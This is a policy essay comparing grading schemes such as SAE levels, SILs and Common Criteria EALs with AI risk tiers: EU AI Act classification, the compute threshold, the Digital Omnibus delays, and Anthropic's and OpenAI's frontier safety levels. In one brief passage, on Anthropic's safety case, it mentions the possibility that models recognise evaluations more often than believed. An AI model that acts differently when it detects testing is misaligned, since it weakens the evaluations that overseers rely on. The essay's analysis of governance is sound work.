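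General-purpose models are missing from the pyramid. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the chapter on these models was among the changes the Parliament and the Council made to the original proposal. The same page explains that the Act regulates AI *systems* by their risks but general-purpose *models* by their capabilities, so it would be hard to show both in one diagram.

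The pyramid summarizes the kinds of rules fairly well. It is less useful for checking compliance, since a company that finds its product in the "high" layer might not look for duties in the layer below. Its shape also implies that few systems are high-risk, which is a forecast about the market and not part of the law.

### How a provider's purpose decides the tier

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on its field of application, not its architecture. The same document-analysis software could be high-risk in a personnel department and unregulated in a marketing department. The classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which the provider decides, much as a carmaker's design intent determines an SAE level.

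The Act is stricter than SAE's standard about where to look for that intention. Article 3 defines the intended purpose by the information the provider gives in the instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a manual describes a program as a filing aid but the advertisements promise that it finds the best candidates, the provider can't rely on the manual alone. Tesla would have found it harder to keep its two accounts of its software separate under such a rule.

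Customers can also change a system's tier. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 6(3) gives providers a way out of the high-risk tier, but only for uses listed in Annex III. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

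- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that finds duplicate job applications would probably be exempt from the high-risk tier, but one that ranks applicants would not, because it influences the hiring decision. The ranking program would almost certainly also involve *profiling*, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data, and a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is always high-risk if it profiles people.

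The provider judges whether the exemption applies and doesn't need the authorities' approval in advance. It has to write down its reasoning before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it chose the lower tier to avoid the rules.

Companies have an obvious reason to understate risk. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company of 50 people between €216,000 and €319,000 for one product in the first year. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower tier. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but they found no official method for calculating either, so a company could arrive at a lower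 tier without falsifying anything.

### What "high-risk" leaves out

The "high-risk" label grades hazard, so it doesn't reflect a system's safeguards or how well the system works. A program for sorting job applications is high-risk whether it is accurate and carefully tested or rejects good candidates almost at random. Once the rules apply, a provider may sell a high-risk system only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so a buyer who avoids the label might choose a product that nobody had to test.

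The tiers also reflect how valuable lawmakers consider a use. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the intrusion is just as great in the permitted cases. Lawmakers put those cases in a lower tier because they considered the purpose more important.

The new ban on sexual images departs from this pattern because it depends partly on safeguards. It covers tools made to produce such images, and any image generator that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban can therefore apply to one generator and not to another with the same abilities and intended purpose. This makes it harder for a provider to escape the ban by declaring an innocent purpose, but it requires authorities to judge how good the provider's filters are.

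### How companies classify their systems

In March 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported an attempt to classify 106 AI systems for ordinary business functions using the available drafts of the law, which was still being negotiated. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, took the systems from a public library. It found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%) and one that might be banned. The risk level of the remaining 42 (40%) was unclear.

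The uncertainty was concentrated in certain departments, such as accounting and finance, where the risk level of seven of the ten systems was unclear. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk. Many of the difficulties came from undefined terms. For example, it was unclear whether a system that a company uses to meet a legal duty to look for fraud is working "on behalf of" the police.

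Between 18% and 58% of the sample was high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had expected 5–15% of all AI applications to be high-risk. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the higher class to be safe, but EU officials told it that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower one. The examples came from a library, so they can't show how common each class is in the market, but the range does show how much the high-risk share depended on interpretation.

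A related organisation repeated the exercise with the final law and a much larger sample. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 628 German AI startups with 2,451 uses between them. A language model classified the uses from descriptions on the startups' websites, and people reviewed the results. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use:

| Result | Startups | Share of those classified |
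|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Banned | 0 | 0% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | Left out |

The classification was unclear for 11%, well below the 40% in 2023. The Act's final text may be clearer, but the samples and methods differ too much to prove it. Some startups could not be classified because their websites left out necessary details. For example, whether a platform that analyses batteries is high-risk may depend on whether it performs a safety function.

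The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, whereas the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified startups by their riskiest application. The institute's results therefore don't support its conclusion that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups". The startups had about four uses each. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one. Uses within one company tend to be similar, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the figure further.

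It found no sign that investors avoided high-risk startups, which had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But the funding data are from July 2024, the month before the Act came into force, so they are weak evidence of how investors read the tiers now.

Neither study involved watching companies classify their own products. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) did this in *Self-Service or Not?*, with 78 employees at a company of more than 100,000 people. They built an online questionnaire that led to a risk class, observed 11 employees using it and then let the other 67 use it alone. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 mentioned the question about whether any of 20 other EU product laws required an outside assessment.

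Several of the 11 people observed considered how their system might be misused instead of its intended use, and often chose the wrong class as a result. Others struggled with "safety component", which the Act defines differently from some of the product laws it refers to. An engineer who knows one of those laws well could misclassify a system without noticing. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't report how many people chose each class or how many were wrong, so their figures measure difficulty rather than error rates. Participants had these difficulties even though they were trying to classify their systems correctly, had explanations and examples on the screen, and had no fine or sale at stake.

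### The compute threshold

For general-purpose models, lawmakers set a numerical threshold that requires much less interpretation. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, a computer's arithmetic steps.

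Developers can estimate this in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in the model. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. This formula covers only the main training run, but later training and the creation of artificial training data also count towards the legal total.

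Suppose a rival trains a model a year later with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. That takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If training methods became three times as efficient over the year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, the second model would be about as capable as one trained on 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations with the old methods. It would be better than the first model, but only the first would be presumed to have systemic risk. Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which doesn't count as training.

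The 10²⁵ threshold can also include models that no longer meet the definition. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as they improve, but the threshold stays the same. A model that was among the best in 2023 may still be above the threshold even though dozens of newer models outperform it.

The Act has remedies for both errors. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as test results, model size and number of users. Finally, it can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which is faster than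 passing a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can object.

A developer can calculate compute before training begins, which gives it one advantage over tests like the ones that revealed Astra's abilities. A crude number that triggers scrutiny early may be useful, provided the Commission uses its power to correct the results.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules still don't apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development that month.

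In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It left the dates as follows:

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
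| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI output, for generators already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have lasting effects because of a grace period for older products. If a provider sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Most software changes often, which limits the loophole, but the rule gives providers a reason to postpone improvements.

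The omnibus also changed which AI systems are in the high-risk tier. Lawmakers rewrote the definition of "safety component", which had confused people in both the 2023 study and the later one by Schnitzer and colleagues. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

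The duty to register systems exempt under Article 6(3) survived in a simpler form. The Parliament and the Council restored it in their agreement of May 2026, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Without the register, outsiders would have no systematic way to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

Official guidance on classification was also late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the draft treats the intended purpose as critical to the analysis. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, asked for more legal certainty on that concept and on safety components.

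### Predictable tiers and lock-in

There is a good case for fixed tiers despite these problems. A company that wants to sell software for sorting job applications can see from Annex III, before it writes any code, that strict rules will apply. It doesn't have to estimate the probability of discrimination and hope that 27 national authorities agree. The tiers also keep duties roughly proportionate, since nearly half of the startups that the appliedAI Institute classified would have almost none. Even DIHK, which complains about the details, welcomes the risk-based approach. A company also can't lower a legal tier by revising its own policy, as it can with a voluntary framework.

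However, the predictability depends on lawmakers keeping to their timetable. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent the money more than a year earlier than necessary, while those that waited gained from the delay. Companies may find the next deadline less convincing as a result.

The omnibus gives mixed evidence of regulatory lock-in. It was signed less than eight months after it was proposed, so the dates and some of the boundaries are clearly not locked in, but the basic structure hardly changed. The European Parliament presented this as a strength in its *AI Act* (2026) press release, because the changes kept the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sees it as a missed opportunity. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time.

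The amendments kept the main requirements for high-risk systems but changed the treatment of all machinery, so "cosmetic" is too strong a word for them. No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements, so it is too early to say that the tier has proved unsuitable.

Lock-in is more likely where the Act makes some changes easier than others. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III on its own, but only in areas already listed, such as education, employment and policing. If AI causes serious harm in an unlisted area, lawmakers will have to amend the Act. The compute threshold is easier to change, but it becomes outdated much faster. None of the omnibus's 47 recitals, which explain its amendments, mentions the threshold.

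## What the schemes have in common and what they predict for AI tiers

A grade is usually incomplete without its context. An SAE level needs an operational design domain, a readiness level needs an environment, and a safety integrity level (SIL) needs a function. An AI Safety Level (ASL) needs a model and a threat to guard against, and a tier under the AI Act needs an intended purpose. People repeat the number, leave out the context and assume the grade covers whatever matters to them. A driver may conclude that it is safe to look away, and an investor may conclude that a product is almost finished.

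| Scheme | Who grades | Evidence needed | Who misread it, and how | Direction | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | Carmakers | Design intent | Drivers and buyers, as a ranking of quality or permission to look away | Too favourable | Limits on marketing terms; rules for supervised systems |
| Readiness levels | Developers or assessors | Tests in a stated environment | Managers and funders, as a measure of the work left or of a whole system | Too favourable | Guidelines; proposals for extra scales |
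| SILs | Plant designers, suppliers, certifiers | Risk analysis, failure data, audits | Equipment buyers, as a property of a part | Too favourable | Stricter rules on failure data; advice to salespeople |
| Biosafety levels | Laboratories, under official guidance | Assessment of the germ and the work | Laboratories, as fixed by the germ's risk group | Either | WHO dropped the levels; the US kept them |
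| ASLs | Anthropic | Model evaluations | Reporters, as a rating of the model | Too alarming | Risk Reports beside the levels |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | OpenAI | Capability tests, expert judgement | Some reporters, as the threat from the released product | Too alarming | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act tiers | Providers, subject to challenge | Intended purpose | Employees classifying systems, as a matter of possible misuse | Not measured | Clearer definitions; draft guidance |

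Buyers misread both SAE levels and SILs, even though SILs have better evidence behind them. SILs rest partly on failure rates, while SAE levels are "assigned, rather than measured", according to the standard, as quoted by Canellas and Haga. The direction of the misreading seems to depend more on what a scale grades than on the evidence behind it. People read carmakers' and valve makers' levels as praise, whereas a high rating for an AI model is a warning, even if it also works as an advertisement.

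The older cases suggest six predictions for AI tiers.

### A label for safeguards becomes a label for the product

Sellers treated the SIL, which is a requirement on a function, as a feature of a valve, and laboratories treated a germ's risk group as if it determined the room's biosafety level. Axios made a similar mistake with ASL-3, and Android Central's "threat level" for Astra was a related error.

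Other outlets described the ratings correctly, and there is no good count of how many did not. The prediction would be less likely to be right if a survey found that most customers could explain what a tier applies to, or if Anthropic published Risk Reports for several years and nobody condensed them into a new label.

### Developers overstate to investors and understate to regulators

Tesla is the clearest case, because public records let outsiders compare its promises to customers and investors with its letters to the DMV. Applicants for European grants have reasons to report a higher or lower readiness level, and a provider under the AI Act can save money by choosing a lower tier. OpenAI once had a contractual reason to declare AGI early, and Karnofsky described pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models had not reached the most expensive thresholds.

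The companies' declarations mostly contradict the prediction. Anthropic activated ASL-3 and OpenAI applied its High rating as precautions. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Anthropic announced, in a filing that investors and regulators could both read, that it had met its research threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model and said that no incident had prompted it.

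These are counterexamples, but none of the ratings stopped a company from selling its product. A harder test would be a rating that forces a company to withdraw a profitable model when the company could plausibly have argued for a lower rating. Outsiders also have little evidence like Tesla's letters to show whether AI companies describe their models differently in private.

### Systems cluster just below thresholds

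Carmakers sell "Level 2++" systems that do more than Mercedes's abandoned Level 3 feature but stay below the level at which permits are required. When a higher grade is rewarded, people aim for just above the threshold instead. Analysts counted harmless failures to get a valve past the minimum for SIL 2, and a grant applicant at TRL 5 has a reason to claim TRL 6. A better prediction is therefore that systems will cluster on whichever side of a threshold is rewarded.

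The only AI evidence so far is METR's estimate of 1.97, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. One estimate cannot show clustering near thresholds, and Anthropic declared its threshold met in November.

The EU's compute threshold will allow a better test. If developers are avoiding it, a chart of models by training compute should show a bulge just under 10²⁵ operations and a gap just above, whereas a smooth curve would suggest that they aren't. Providers have to notify the Commission only about models that cross the threshold, so the Commission would need to collect figures for models below it separately.

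### Tiers in law outlast their technical basis

For more than three years, California's rules cited a superseded edition of the driving automation levels. American weapons law has kept the phrase "relevant environment" for two decades. American permit rules still exempt supervised driving, despite the evidence that people supervise machines badly.

Among AI tiers, the EU's compute threshold is the most likely to become outdated in the same way. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

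Some evidence also points against lock-in. EU lawmakers changed the Act's dates and some of its definitions in less than eight months, and the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. If the Commission updates the threshold before it is badly out of date, the prediction of lock-in will have failed in the case where it looks strongest.

### Buyers take a tested component for a safe system

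A plant with a "SIL 3 capable" sensor may have a safety function that only meets SIL 1, and an "ASIL D" chip can run a flawed driving program without error. AI companies mostly grade models, but their customers use products that combine a model with tools, stored data and other software.

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and warned that several models that are each below a threshold might exceed it together. Developers can also make a model more capable after its evaluation by adding software around it or giving it more computation per answer.

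OpenAI partly allowed for this, since it based Astra's Critical rating on what the model could do with the right tools and access. The AI Act makes a company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool responsible for the tool. There is no clear case yet of a buyer who relied on a model's rating and was let down by the finished product. If buyers routinely demand tests of the whole application, the prediction will probably be wrong.

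### Developers redefine upper tiers as they come near

The older schemes give this prediction the least support. The US Defense Department chose TRL 6 after auditors had recommended TRL 7, and Congress later turned a required certification into a factor to consider. Neither decision was prompted by a technology about to reach a higher level.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Kasirzadeh observed in 2024 that biosafety levels end at 4 while Anthropic's scale had no top, and warned that vague upper levels could turn safety standards into "a moving target". Anthropic later stopped defining future levels. It also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it, and removed a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds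 for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Redefining a tier is not always a way to avoid it. Anthropic's July revision made the research threshold harder to meet, but the company declared the threshold met four months later. OpenAI gave Astra its top cybersecurity rating within weeks of first suspecting that the model qualified for it. The prediction would be wrong if top tiers generally kept their wording, or became stricter, as the first models reached them.

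### A test on computer security

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and it was not used to derive these predictions. A vendor states what its product does to protect itself and its data, a laboratory checks the claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. The result traditionally included an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) defines these levels as a balance between the assurance a buyer gets and the cost and feasibility of getting it.

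At EAL4, evaluators examine the specification, the basic design and part of the code. They test the security functions and check that the product resists attackers with "Enhanced-Basic" ability, one step above "basic". EAL4 requires good commercial development practices and is probably the highest level a company can afford to reach with an existing product line.

An EAL shows how thoroughly evaluators checked a product against a set of requirements, but not what the requirements were. Those often come from a *protection profile*, a standard list for one type of product. People leave out the profile when they cite the EAL.

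Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in October 2002, after Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The main profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and was not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. Jonathan Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet or run email on it.

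Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that an EAL without its profile gives a buyer no useful information. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs the screen black. The current standard requires EAL4 evaluators to analyse part of the code, so by that standard at least, he overstated his case when he wrote that the evaluation need not examine the software at all.

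Microsoft's *Overview*, a paper for customers, conceded that certified products can have vulnerabilities but promised "a higher level of assurance that the product is secure". It named the profile but did not mention the assumption about friendly users. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) called the certificate "heavily touted". Microsoft's later post *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* offered, in its full title, "a measure of how secure" the two systems were.

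Defenders of the standard also saw the problem. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what an EAL shows about security, and noted that protection profiles were optional and not widely adopted. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, partly blamed the standard's own supporters. He thought they had described the levels too generously, a form of "grade inflation", because they worried that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

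The levels were a poor guide to how many known flaws a product had. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched certificates to a public vulnerability database, leaving out smartcards because their flaws rarely appear there. The rank correlation between a product's EAL and its number of known flaws was −0.02, which is almost zero. Products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws, but the correlation was only −0.28, so the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Even this may not be an effect of the evaluation, since products at different levels may also be different kinds of product.

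The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), relied on the number for some years. NIAP (2008) accepted products for evaluation if they followed a government profile or aimed for EAL4. In September 2012 the members of the CCRA, the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's certificates, agreed to move towards profiles that governments, vendors and laboratories would write together. A year later the evaluation laboratory atsec (2013) counted 119 profiles on the official website, none of which had yet come from the new process.

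Since 2014, member countries have recognised certificates based on a collaborative profile, and other certificates only up to EAL2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* notes that NIAP has switched to profiles. NIAP now requires "exact conformance", under which every product in a category must meet the same profile, no more and no less (Patel, 2026, *SoK*), so vendors in that system have no EAL to advertise.

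Two of the predictions fit this history. Microsoft and others treated a level of checking as if it were a property of Windows. Microsoft also told customers that single sign-on, which lets people log in once for several systems, was "composed of evaluated components", although no profile described the whole feature.

The other predictions hold up less well. Vendors had little reason to understate an EAL or stop just short of one, because a certificate gave them access to a market. From July 2002, American agencies generally had to buy evaluated products for national security systems. Microsoft's chief technical officer expected no commercial product to go above EAL4, so we can't tell from the Windows case whether vendors would have redefined the top levels once they reached them. Lock-in was partial, since NIAP abandoned the EALs but the international standard still defines all seven.

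### Where the analogy is weak

AI abilities change within months. The Windows evaluation took three years, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after concluding that it might be Critical. Even with ordinary software, Patel notes, an administrator who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. A grade that would become misleading after a decade for valves could therefore become misleading within a year for AI models. But faster releases also give companies more chances to correct a bad tier.

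The use that a grade depends on is also harder to specify for a general model. A plant designer can name the function that needs a SIL, but nobody can list everything customers will do with a general model. Buyers may therefore be even more likely to treat a tested model as a safe product than the history of components suggests.

Carmakers grade their own features on a scale that a committee wrote, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI control both the scale and the grade. Voluntary AI tiers should therefore be more likely to be redefined and less prone to lock-in. Kasirzadeh argued that companies should be more accountable for rating a model too low, and suggested tying financial obligations to the accuracy of their ratings.

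The choice of cases is another weakness. Driving, readiness and safety levels and the Common Criteria were already notorious for being misread, so they are a less independent test than they seem. Such cases can show how people misread grades but not how often. The fire ratings on storage cabinets, for example, may have worked for decades without anyone writing a critique. A fairer test would draw schemes at random from a catalogue of standards and have people who don't know the predictions look for misreadings.

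### How well the remedies have worked

Giving hazard and safeguards separate names takes little effort and helps specialists, including those at Anthropic, but it has done much less for the public. Biologists have separate scales for the two, and people still confuse them. Some reporters ignored Anthropic's change. Certified software had separate names for the requirements and the level of checking, but buyers often heard only the level. A name like "AI Safety Level" is also easy to read as a rating of how safe the AI is.

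Outside graders have a better record, but much depends on who chooses them. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reported that participants in the American Common Criteria scheme credited independent testing with finding flaws that vendors could then fix and with improving how vendors developed products. GAO also found that nobody had measured the scheme's effectiveness. Vendors could pick any of ten laboratories and negotiate the price, so laboratories had a commercial reason to be lenient.

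Patel, who used to evaluate products at such a laboratory, thinks this matters most in the search for unknown vulnerabilities, because no rule can specify how hard an evaluator should look. Attackers could defeat one certified card-payment keypad by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. Graders of AI should therefore not depend on the developer for their next contract, and they need the right to publish their evidence. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not depend on developers for contracts. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders lose when a grader does not have the right to publish its evidence.

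Review dates in law have a short track record. NHTSA's crash-reporting order runs only until April 2028, so the agency has to decide periodically whether it still wants the reports. But setting a date doesn't ensure that a replacement will be ready. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready, and the collaborative profiles were slow to appear even after governments had agreed on them. Regular maintenance may work better. NIAP (2023) describes technical communities in which agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories keep the profiles up to date.

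Companies can also set dates for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October. That is quick compared with legislation, and the public archive makes it harder to drop a goal quietly. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

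Written safety arguments replace a number with claims that someone can dispute. In its August report, Anthropic divides its case about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR, which reviewed another part of the report, could accept Anthropic's conclusion about risk and still question its conclusion about the threshold, a distinction that a reviewer could not have made with a label like "ASL-3".

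But Anthropic still grades many of its claims in words such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". These are ordinal levels too, so a reader can't multiply them to get a total risk. Long arguments also have few readers. The Common Criteria have always come with public documents that set out what evaluators checked, but Patel says buyers rarely open them.

Protection profiles are a compromise between a bare number and a long argument. A buyer learns that a product met a named set of requirements, which experts can read and revise. An AI equivalent might certify that a chatbot with specified tools and safeguards meets the requirements for customer service, without assigning a level to the underlying model. But profiles have not solved the older problems. Patel's catalogue of failures draws mainly on evaluations against profiles, and includes products whose vendors had excluded the most-used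 features from the evaluation.
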